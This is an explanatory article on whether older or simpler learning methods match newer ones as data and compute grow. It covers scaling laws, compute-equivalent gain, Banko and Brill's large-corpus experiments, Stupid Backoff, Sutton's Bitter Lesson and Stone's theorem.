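# Do simple older learning methods match newer ones when data and computing power are abundant?

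## What does it mean for an old method to match a new one?

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. How well it performs depends on the data, the computing power used in training, and the method, which means the model's design and the procedure for training it. Researchers who publish a new method nearly always include a comparison in which it beats an older one. Some other researchers discount these results, arguing that a simple or old method will do about as well as the newest if it has enough data and computing power.

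Take language models, which predict the next word of a text. Suppose a researcher trains two of them on a few million words: an LSTM, a design from 1997, and a transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots. The transformer predicts clearly better. The researcher then repeats the exercise with vastly more text and computing power, and now the two scores differ only in the second decimal. Has the old method caught up? Someone who answers yes could mean any of these:

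1. *Equal scores at equal cost.* With the same data and the same computing power, the old method does as well as the new one.
2. *Equal scores at a higher cost.* The old method reaches the new one's score, but only with more data, more computing power or both.
3. *The same limit.* As data and computing power grow without end, both methods approach the same best possible score.

These meanings are easy to confuse but very different. An old method that needs more computing power to match a new one could need twice as much or a million times as much. Two methods can also share a limit, meaning that their scores approach the same value as data and computing power grow indefinitely, and still differ at every scale anyone can reach in practice. If the old method keeps improving toward that shared limit, it will reach any score the new method has reached, given enough data and computing power, but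 the amount required may be more than anyone could obtain.

Training also uses two resources, data and computing power. Two methods can train on the same text while one performs ten times as many arithmetic operations per word, so a method that matches another when both have the same data may do worse when both have the same computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with 44 times less computing power. The reduction came from both fewer passes over the images and fewer operations per pass.

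### Loss and scaling laws

The usual score for language models is held-out loss, the average prediction error on text that the model did not see in training, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The average over all tokens (words or pieces of words) is the held-out loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

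Small differences on this scale can matter a great deal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for AI developers and publishes past scores from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the earlier pace, a gap of 0.02, which looks like a tie in a table of results, was about a year of OpenAI's progress.

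Losses are comparable only on the same dataset, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Even then, two models with equal loss could end up unequally useful, because loss measures the raw model after its first stage of training. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

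A single pair of scores also leaves out how each method responds to more resources. A learning curve supplies part of that: it plots performance against the amount of training data. When researchers draw such curves for neural networks, loss tends to fall along a power law toward a floor, and the same shape appears when they vary the size of the model, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) review in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. The version that matters most for comparing costs is the scaling law for training compute:

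L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and L(C) is the held-out loss at that budget. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however much data and compute the trainer adds. For example, many words can follow "I really like", so no model can always predict the next one. The rest of the formula, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A moves the curve up or down, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

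The same compute budget C can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens, and L(C) assumes the best division between the two at every budget. If the reducible loss is a sum of two terms, one falling with model size with exponent α and the other with data with exponent β, the best division gives an exponent for compute of a = αβ/(α+β), which is smaller than either α or β. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the data from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" experiments and obtained exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, which give 0.18 for compute.

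With exponents this small, large reductions in loss take far more compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, where a is the exponent. That is about 50 times with an exponent of 0.18, about 100,000 times with 0.06, and about a million times with 0.05. Lavie and colleagues warn that the exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data.

### Compute-equivalent gain

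Because loss falls so slowly, a difference in loss is a poor guide to the difference in training compute that two methods need. The compute-equivalent gain measures this directly, as how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for enhancements that developers add after the main training. They search published results for two models that are as alike as possible, except that one has the enhancement and the other had more training compute. If the enhanced model scores at least as well, the other model's training compute divided by the enhanced model's is a lower bound on the gain.

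Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* represents a better method as a leftward shift of the whole curve on a graph of capability against compute. The size of the shift is the gain, and it is the same at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues drop this assumption and treat the gain as a function of compute. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute.

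For two methods with the same irreducible loss, setting their losses equal and solving for the old method's budget gives

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

where C is the budget of the new method. If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with every increase in compute.

Two invented cases show how differently loss and the compute required can behave. Both leave out E and measure compute in multiples of a reference budget, at which the old method has a loss of 1.00.

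| Exponents (old, new) | Compute | Loss, old | Loss, new | Gap in loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 3 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 10^4 | 0.631 | 0.597 | 0.034 | 3 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 10^8 | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.021 | 3 |
| 0.05, 0.06 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0.06 | 10^4 | 0.631 | 0.575 | 0.056 | 6.3 |
| 0.05, 0.06 | 10^8 | 0.398 | 0.331 | 0.067 | 40 |

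When the exponents are equal, switching to the new method has the same effect as tripling the compute, so its loss is always 3^(−0.05), or 0.947, times that of the old one. The gap between the losses shrinks from 0.053 to 0.021 as compute grows by a factor of 100 million, so a plot of the losses would show two curves converging. Measured losses look even closer because they also include the irreducible loss, which is the same for both methods. Adding 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues use for web text, gives final losses of 2.298 for the old method and 2.277 for the new one, less than one percent apart. Yet the old method still needs three times the compute to match the new one, as it did at the start.

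With unequal exponents, the methods tie at the reference budget. A researcher who tested them only there would report, correctly, that the old method is as good as the new one. At 10,000 times the budget the old method needs about 6 times the compute to keep up, and at 100 million times it needs about 40. A training run that costs 10 million dollars with the new method would cost 400 million with the old one, if compute were the only expense, and the extra 390 million would buy a difference of 0.067 in loss. Past this point the gap in loss actually begins to narrow, while the gain goes on growing. (These gains take the new method's budget as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget, and by that convention the figures are 4.6 and 22.)

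So two methods can score almost equally even when one needs much more compute, and a shrinking gap in scores is not evidence that the gap in compute is shrinking. Researchers dispute whether the exponents of real methods differ, but the gain from a new method can depend on scale even if they don't. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared two rules for dividing compute between model size and data: one that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and one from the Chinchilla experiments. They estimate that the newer rule is worth 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM, from 2022. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, allow for an extreme case in which a new algorithm brings no benefit until its users have more compute.

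### What a wrong irreducible loss does to the comparison

Leaving out E is easy in an invented case. With real models a researcher observes only the total loss and has to estimate how much of it is irreducible. The estimate matters because of how researchers find the exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss L − E falls along a straight line whose slope is −a. Subtract the wrong E and the slope changes. If R is the true reducible loss at some budget and the estimate of E is too low by an amount d, then

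apparent exponent = a × R / (R + d)

Suppose R is 0.4 and the true exponent is 0.05. An estimate of E that is 0.1 too low gives an apparent exponent of 0.04, and one that is 0.1 too high gives 0.067. Either way, the exponent is off by at least 0.01, the difference between 0.05 and 0.06 that produced the 40-fold gain above. Errors of this size in E are realistic. The original Chinchilla analysis put E at 1.69, and two later refits of the same experiments, one by Barkeshli and colleagues, put it at about 1.8.

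Some studies leave out E, which is the same as setting it to zero. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. In their example of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, leaving out E changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and increased the error of the fit almost tenfold. They add that total loss plotted on logarithmic axes should therefore form a curve, and that straightening it by subtracting E requires an extremely accurate estimate of E, especially for the largest models.

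An error in E distorts the better method's curve more, because that method has less reducible loss left. If E is too low, the better method's curve flattens more, and the older method seems to be catching up when it is not. If E is too high, the effect is reversed. These errors matter little when the loss is far above E. Gundlach and colleagues, who worked with small models, found that their exponents barely moved when they varied E within a reasonable range. This matches the formula, in which an error of 0.1 in E shifts the exponent by only about 4 percent when the reducible loss is 2.5.

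All of these calculations give both methods the same irreducible loss, E. Gundlach and colleagues defend this by arguing that irreducible loss is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability of the text itself, and so should not vary between models. That is reasonable for flexible methods but fails for very simple ones. Barkeshli and colleagues roughly estimate the irreducible loss at 3.18 for a collection of educational web pages, and at 5.40 for artificial text they generated using only the frequencies of neighbouring token pairs in those pages. A method that looks only at the preceding token can learn only those frequencies, so its loss on the real pages would level off around 5.4, however much compute it used. For losses below that level, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old method reach them.

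### Convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers

Methods differ in their inductive bias, an assumption built into a method that makes it favour some solutions before it is given any data. Most comparisons between old and new methods involve three families of neural network, each with its own bias.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one place can detect it anywhere in the image. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

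An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of fixed size. Learned gates control what it retains and discards. Anything the network uses from the start of a long text must fit in that memory. Each step also depends on the one before it, which slows training on chips that do many calculations at once.

In a transformer, each position in a sequence can use information directly from other positions, however distant, and the network computes how much weight to give each one based on their content. The design has few built-in assumptions about order or distance, so a transformer must learn from data much of what is built into a convolutional network. A vision transformer applies the same design to images by splitting each image into patches and treating them as a sequence.

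## What did the first experiments with very large datasets find, and what was concluded from them?

Around 2000, researchers in language processing still trained their methods on about a million words of text, although by some estimates the web already held more than 500 billion. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker and had limited time. Inventing a new learning method or designing more sophisticated features would have taken a lot of work, so they first tried giving existing methods much more text.

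### A thousand times more text

The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". A marker replaced the word in a sentence, and the program had to pick the right one. For most language tasks, people must label the training examples by hand. Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper from the same year, estimated that checking the part of speech of a billion words one by one would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. Confusable words don't need hand labeling, because in well-edited text the word on the page is almost always the right answer.

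The two researchers assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested on a million words from the Wall Street Journal that they had kept out of the training text. Three of their four methods used nearby words and short combinations of words and parts of speech as clues. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue occurs with each candidate word and combines the counts as if the clues were independent. The perceptron and winnow give every clue a weight and correct the weights after each mistake, the perceptron by addition and winnow by multiplication. The fourth method, a memory-based learner, was much simpler. It looked up which candidate had occurred most often between the same two neighbouring words.

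For all four methods, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the corpus size, so each tenfold increase in text added a similar number of percentage points, up to a billion words. This trend was not apparent from the usual million words. When Banko and Brill plotted winnow's accuracy up to that size on a linear horizontal axis, the curve seemed to be levelling off.

The choice of method still seemed to matter when data was abundant, although people often cite this experiment as evidence that it doesn't. The companion paper compares five methods, and the simplest, a memory-based learner, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. It may have fallen behind partly because it used only the two neighbouring words as clues.

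More data outweighed the differences between methods. The worst of the five methods, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best trained on one million, and the memory-based learner needed only 10 million words to beat all the others trained on one million. In both cases, the weaker method won because it had ten or twenty times as much data.

With more data, the methods also made more similar mistakes. When one of two learners Banko and Brill compared was wrong, the other was right 26 percent of the time after a million words of training and 16 percent after a billion. Combining three learners by vote therefore helped on very small corpora, added little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest corpora.

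More data could not have fixed some of the remaining mistakes. In a sample of winnow's errors after training on a billion words, 57 percent involved an informative word that had not occurred in the training text, so a larger corpus might have fixed them. Another 42 percent were sentences such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the clues available to winnow were not enough to determine the correct word, though a human reader has no trouble with the sentence. Winnow used too little of the context, and a method that used more of the sentence could make fewer of these errors.

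The gains in accuracy also required more storage, because the learned models kept growing with the corpus. Banko and Brill warned that a model trained on a billion words would be too large for some applications unless it could be compressed.

### Why unlabelled text was a poor substitute

Labelled data is rarely free, so Banko and Brill also tried combining a million labelled words with a large amount of unlabelled text. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on random resamples of the labelled words and ran them on the unlabelled text. When all ten classifiers agreed on an answer, Banko and Brill treated it as correct, added the example to the training data and retrained.

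| Training data | Accuracy, then/than | Accuracy, among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| The same, plus 10 million words with automatic labels | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| The same, plus 100 million | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.78% | 90.21% |

As the researchers added automatically labelled text, accuracy improved for a while and then declined. They thought this was probably because examples on which ten classifiers agree are a biased sample of the language, and the bias eventually cancels the benefit of the extra text. When they accepted every automatic label instead of only the unanimous ones, accuracy with 500 million words fell to 76 percent for "then" and "than", and to 53 percent for "among" and "between", which is barely better than guessing.

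Banko and Brill found that choosing which examples to label gave higher accuracy than labelling the same number at random. They picked half of the examples at random and half from the cases where the ten classifiers disagreed most. The advantage increased with the size of the pool they could choose from.

They concluded that researchers should put more effort into building large labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. This advice didn't depend on the methods being equally good, and some methods did better than others in their experiments.

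### Learning curves that cross

The ranking of methods also changed with the amount of data in ordinary prediction problems, such as approving credit or detecting spam. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 datasets, the largest with about two million examples. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above some threshold, and the result of each test determines the next one. The tree can represent much more complicated patterns, but it needs more examples to find them reliably.

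An earlier study had found that logistic regression beat C4.5, the usual decision-tree program, on a popular collection of test problems. Perlich and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the small size of those datasets. They trained both methods on steadily larger samples from each dataset, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the resulting learning curves. Logistic regression tended to win on small samples and trees on large ones, often within the same dataset.

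Which method did better also depended on how easily the signal could be separated from the noise. Logistic regression tended to remain the better choice when this was hard, while trees did best with large samples and classes that were easy to tell apart. In 1996, however, Ron Kohavi had compared trees with naive Bayes on nine datasets and found that on only one of them did the leading method change with sample size. He judged that more data would not change the order in most cases. Perlich and colleagues' result is stronger because they used many more datasets and much larger ones, though it concerns a different pair of methods.

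Crossing learning curves make it harder to choose a method. A common procedure is to set aside part of the data, train each candidate on the rest and keep the one that does best on the part set aside. If the curves cross, that method may do worse than another at the sample size that matters. In this study, as in Banko and Brill's, the simpler method fell behind as the amount of data grew.

### Stupid Backoff

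Google's translation team found a case in which a very simple method did catch up. Translation programs of the time combined two models. One estimated how well an English sentence matched the foreign original, and had to learn from existing translations. The other, a language model, estimated how likely the sentence was as English, and could learn from any English text. Brants, Dean and colleagues (2008) explain in the patent application for their system, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, that such text could run to hundreds of billions of words or more.

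Their language model stored counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. To score a possible next word, it divided the count of the sequence ending in that word by the count of the sequence without it. Many reasonable sequences never occur in the training text, so this division alone would give them a score of zero and rule them out. Methods for giving them a positive score are called smoothing.

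The team called its own way Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, which they set at 0.4. For a word w after the words a and b, where f is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus:

S(w | a b) = f(a b w) / f(a b), if f(a b w) is above zero

S(w | a b) = 0.4 × S(w | b), otherwise

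If "b w" is missing too, the program applies the penalty again and uses the frequency of w alone.

Here is an example with invented counts for the phrase "drink cold tea". In a corpus of 10 million words, "drink cold" occurs 40 times, but "tea" never follows it. The program therefore backs off to "cold", which occurs 5,000 times, 25 of them before "tea". With the 0.4 penalty for backing off, the score is 0.4 × 25/5,000, or 0.002. In a corpus a hundred times larger, "drink cold" occurs 4,000 times and "tea" follows it 24 times, so the score is 24/4,000, or 0.006, with no penalty.

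These scores are not true probabilities. In the smaller corpus, the relative frequencies of the words that did follow "drink cold" already add up to 1, so the extra 0.002 for "tea" takes the total above 1. A held-out loss calculated from these scores would not be meaningful, so the team judged the method by the quality of the translations. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

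The leading method was Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995. *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) had compared the main smoothing methods across different corpora and amounts of training data, and a version of Kneser-Ney performed best. Kneser-Ney subtracts a small discount from every count and shares out the freed probability among the other words. It also takes into account how many different words each word follows, which Stupid Backoff does not. "Francisco" may be common in a corpus, but it nearly always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it little probability after any other word.

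Brants and four colleagues published the experiments in 2007. Kneser-Ney gave better translations than Stupid Backoff when the corpus was small, but the gap narrowed as the corpus grew. It was slight at about 31 billion words, the largest corpus they used to train Kneser-Ney. Training on that corpus took two days with Kneser-Ney and eight hours with Stupid Backoff. They then trained Stupid Backoff alone on about two trillion words, and the translations were still improving, though slowly.

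The gap closed because both methods use the same counts and differ mainly in how they treat rare and missing sequences, so their results become more similar as the corpus grows. A typical Kneser-Ney discount is about 0.75. For a sequence that occurs once, the discount removes most of the count, and the rules for sharing out probability matter a great deal. For one that occurs 24 times, it leaves 23.25, and the two methods give nearly the same answer. This explanation does not apply to methods that learn different kinds of pattern.

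In this case, the simple method was also the newer one, by twelve years. It made training on a much larger corpus practical, but this advantage soon shrank. By 2013 researchers could build a Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion words on a single machine in under three days, and a year later others built one from 975 billion words.

In 2009, three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued as a general lesson in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already produce transcripts and translations in the course of their work. They therefore advised researchers to look for tasks and methods that can use existing data instead of waiting for hand-labelled collections. They also held that, for many tasks, a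 program needed no representation of text beyond words and combinations of words.

Their comparison gives the simple model more data than the elaborate one. This fairly described the choice many engineers faced, since elaborate methods were often too slow or too dependent on hand labelling to use the whole web. It does not show which model would do better if both could train on all of that data.

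### A plain network on graphics processors

In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at a Swiss research institute showed that more computing power could improve the results of an old method. They trained plain neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, to recognize handwritten digits. The training procedure, backpropagation, had been standard since the 1980s. Graphics processors made it up to about 40 times faster, so the group could train networks with many layers and up to about 12 million weights. They also rotated, stretched and bent the training images slightly on each pass, which gave the networks a practically endless supply of new examples.

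The best plain network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The previous record, set by a convolutional network, was 39. A difference of four digits is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it clearly matched a design made for images.

The distortions account for part of this result. A 7 that leans a little is still a 7, and researchers usually build some of that knowledge into an image model's design, but Cireșan and colleagues put it into the training data. The result therefore shows that an old design can compete on a task with small, centred images when it has a good training recipe and enough computing power. Two years later, the same group reduced the error to 23 digits with a committee of convolutional networks, a more specialized design that also benefited from the faster hardware.

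### What replaced these methods

Neural networks replaced methods based on word counts in both language modelling and translation. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) lists perplexity scores on a billion-word benchmark. The natural logarithm of a perplexity is the held-out loss.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (5-grams), Katz smoothing | 1.74 billion | 79.9 | 4.38 |
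| Word counts (5-grams), Kneser-Ney smoothing | 1.76 billion | 67.6 | 4.21 |
| Skip-grams (word sequences with gaps) | 33 billion | 52.9 | 3.97 |
| Recurrent neural network | 20 billion | 51.3 | 3.94 |
| All of them combined | | 41.0 | 3.71 |

At a billion words, Kneser-Ney smoothing still had a loss 0.17 lower than a smoothing method from 1987, and the recurrent network's loss was another 0.28 lower. The skip-gram model, which uses no neural network, came within 0.03 of the recurrent network. Combining the models lowered the loss by a further 0.22, so they had learned partly different things. Banko and Brill's learners, by contrast, gained nothing from being combined by voting at this corpus size. Predicting the next word is much harder than choosing between two words, and it leaves methods more room to differ.

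The skip-gram model did not stay close for long. In 2016 Google researchers reached a perplexity of 30.0 on the same benchmark with an LSTM of about a billion parameters, a loss of 3.40. Simple word-count models had probably met their limit much earlier. An informal IBM estimate from around 2000 was that models of word pairs stop improving after several hundred million words, and models of word triples after a few billion. (Researchers have since built far larger word-count models, mainly to support neural ones.)

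In translation, the newer neural method needed more data to beat the older phrase-based one, which stores short phrases with their translations. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) gives BLEU scores for three systems on eleven corpora, from under a million words to several hundred million. On the smallest, a neural system scored 1.6, while a phrase-based system scored 16.4, or 21.8 with a large language model of the kind Google had built. On the largest, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based systems 28.6 and 30.4, so anyone who had compared them only on the smallest corpus would have wrongly dismissed neural translation.

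Adding the large language model raised the phrase-based system's score by 5.4 points on the smallest corpus but only 1.8 on the largest. That model was trained on extra text in Spanish, the language of the translations, that the neural system did not have. The neural system still overtook the phrase-based system with the large language model, despite using less data in total, so the older method did not lose simply because it had too little data.

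### The bitter lesson and a reply

By 2019 neural networks had outperformed other methods in vision, speech and translation. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but as the cost of computation falls exponentially, the built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way, and a more general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program.

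The essay supports this with four examples. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search succeeded in Go too, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

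In the histories Sutton describes in his essay, methods that could use more computation replaced the others, and the others did not catch up when computers became faster. In terms of scaling laws, he favours the method whose loss falls faster as compute grows, even if it starts out worse. Such a method may be old or new. This is different from claiming that old methods catch up when they get enough computing power, and in some ways the opposite. Sutton gives no reason to think that two general learning methods, such as an LSTM and a transformer, will end up equal.

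Sutton's four success stories are weaker evidence because he chose them afterwards and doesn't count the general methods that received more computation and still failed. The stories also compare whole research programmes over decades, in which data, hardware and methods all changed together. They make a good case against relying on hand-built knowledge, but we cannot learn from them how much computation the losing methods would have needed to keep up.

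Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had moved from designing the features an image program looks for to designing the network itself. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object stays the same when it moves across the image. Brooks also objected that learning systems needed enormous datasets where a child needs a few examples, and that computing costs were no longer falling as they used to. He thought a fair comparison should count all the resources a solution uses, including energy and human labour.

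The point about convolution is strong, and Sutton half concedes it in his own essay when he notes that modern vision networks still use convolution "and certain kinds of invariances". He could answer that this is a far weaker assumption than a hand-designed edge detector and leaves nearly everything else to learning. That seems right, but it replaces a rule against built-in knowledge with the question of how much to build in, and the answer can depend on how much data and compute are available. Brooks's doubt about computing costs has mattered less so far, because AI companies made up for slower progress in chips by spending far more on them. Cost does affect who can follow Sutton's advice, because a general method that wins only with a very large budget is of little use to researchers who will never have one.

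## Why would methods converge as data grows, and why might they not?

Stupid Backoff caught up with Kneser-Ney because a larger corpus left fewer rare sequences for the two methods to treat differently. Similar reasoning applies to learning methods in general. When examples are scarce, many patterns fit them equally well, and which one a method learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it starts with. Each further example rules out some of the wrong patterns, until the data alone determine the answer and those assumptions hardly matter.

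The advantage of a good initial guess can shrink to almost nothing as data grows. Suppose "tea" follows "green" 30 percent of the time, and two programs estimate this share from text. One starts with a guess of 30 percent and the other with 10 percent, and each gives its guess the weight of 50 observations. If the text matches the true share, the first program's estimate stays at 30 percent, while the second's rises to 20 percent after 50 observations, 28.2 percent after 500 and 29.8 percent after 5,000.

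The badly informed program recovers only because it can revise its guess. If its design fixed the share at 10 percent, no amount of text would help. So the argument for convergence applies only to methods flexible enough to represent the right answer.

### Stone's theorem

Some very simple methods are that flexible. A nearest-neighbour program just stores its examples. To label a new case, it finds the k most similar stored examples and assigns the most common label among them.

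In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that the error rate of this method approaches the best possible one as the number of examples, n, grows. The best possible error is that of someone who knows the exact probability of every label for every case. The result holds whatever the relationship between cases and labels, provided that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases and that k meets two conditions:

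- k grows without limit, so that the vote averages out the noise in individual labels.
- k/n shrinks to zero, so that the voters are a vanishing fraction of the data and stay close to the new case.

Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions. The program then uses 1,000 neighbours when it has a million examples and 10,000 when it has 100 million.

Copying the label of a single neighbour doesn't achieve the best possible error, even with unlimited data. Suppose every case has a usual label, which is right 90 percent of the time, so the best possible error is 10 percent. The copied label is wrong whenever either the neighbour or the new case, but not both, has the unusual label. That happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time.

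This was the first proof that some method reaches the best possible error on every problem. *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) recounts that Stone's result also covers predicting quantities, and other simple methods, such as averaging all the examples in the same small cell. If a modern neural network also reaches the best possible error, it matches nearest neighbours as the amount of data grows without limit.

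Methods often tie on a stricter test too, in which statisticians judge each method by its error on the hardest problem in some class. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that many distinct methods are optimal by this standard. These methods could still differ greatly on easier problems, and Maleki and colleagues ask whether a refined standard could tell the methods apart.

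### Why the limit can be out of reach

Stone's theorem sets no limit on how much data convergence may take. If each of 10 billion equally common cases were permanently labelled by a coin toss, the best possible error would be zero. But a program trained on 100 million examples would have seen at most 1 percent of the cases and could only guess the rest, so it would be wrong about 49.5 percent of the time, whether it used a transformer or nearest neighbours.

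One can build such a problem for any method and any amount of data. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, explain that for any method and any proposed rate, however slow, there is a problem on which the method's error approaches the best possible error more slowly than that. Any guarantee about the speed of learning therefore has to assume something about the problem. Real problems have regularities that coin tosses lack, and a method learns quickly when its inductive bias fits those regularities.

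Nearest neighbours can improve very slowly as data grows, even when the problem has an obvious regularity. Suppose a program predicts a quantity from d measurements, each between 0 and 1, with the examples spread evenly over the possible values. The true quantity changes gradually, by about 0.1 between cases about 0.1 apart, and the recorded values contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. How many examples does the program need for a typical error of about 0.1?

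A nearest-neighbour program has to average 100 neighbours to reduce the noise to 1/√100, or 0.1. All 100 must lie in a box around the new case with sides of roughly 0.1, or their true values will differ too much. If each case has d input variables, such a box contains a fraction 0.1^d of the examples, so the program needs about 100 × 10^d of them. For an error of 0.05, it needs 400 neighbours in a box with sides of 0.05, which takes 400 × 20^d examples.

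| Measurements (d) | Examples for an error of 0.1 | Examples for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | 10^786 | 4 × 10^1022 |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the exponent for squared error as 2s/(2s+d), where s measures how smooth the target is and d is the number of measurements. In the example s is 1, so the exponent is one half with two measurements, one sixth with ten and nearly zero with 784. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) adds that distances between points become almost equal in high dimensions, so near neighbours are barely closer than far ones.

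Real data are usually easier to learn from than this. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that data with many dimensions often have a simple structure, either because most of the dimensions are irrelevant or because the data lie near a curve or surface. A photograph of a cup has many thousands of pixels, but most of the variation between such photographs might come from about ten factors, such as angle, distance and lighting. Even if nearest neighbours could exploit this structure fully, the number of examples it needs would only fall from something like the last row of the table to the third row, which is still a trillion.

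A method designed to use only the two measurements that matter, out of ten, needs 10,000 examples to reach an error of 0.1. Nearest neighbours needs 100 million times as many. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data for the first method and about 4,000 times as much for nearest neighbours, which raises the ratio between them to about 26 billion. Both methods approach the same limit, so the difference in their errors vanishes with enough data. But the lower the target error, the more data nearest neighbours needs relative to the other method.

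### Methods that stop improving

Other methods level off above the best possible error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained speech recognizers of different sizes on up to about 12,000 hours of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for much longer. An old method can therefore look worse than it is if researchers add data without enlarging the model.

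Enlarging a model doesn't help if its design excludes something the task requires. Banko and Brill's memory-based learner used only the two neighbouring words, and more storage would not have let it use a third. Wang (2026) proves a simple version of this in *Coupled Scaling*, using a mathematical model where a task is a sum of independent components. However large the method, its loss cannot fall below the combined weight of the components its design cannot represent.

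LSTMs are a less clear case. An LSTM's memory has a fixed size while it reads, but designers can build LSTMs with larger memories, so how much the fixed size limits them depends on how fast the memory needed grows with the length of the text.

### Does a better method change the exponent?

Two methods that are both flexible enough to reach the best possible error would converge if they had unlimited data. Real datasets are finite, so the comparison depends on how quickly each method's error approaches that minimum as data grows. If both follow a power law with the same exponent, the older method needs only a constant multiple of the newer method's data to match it.

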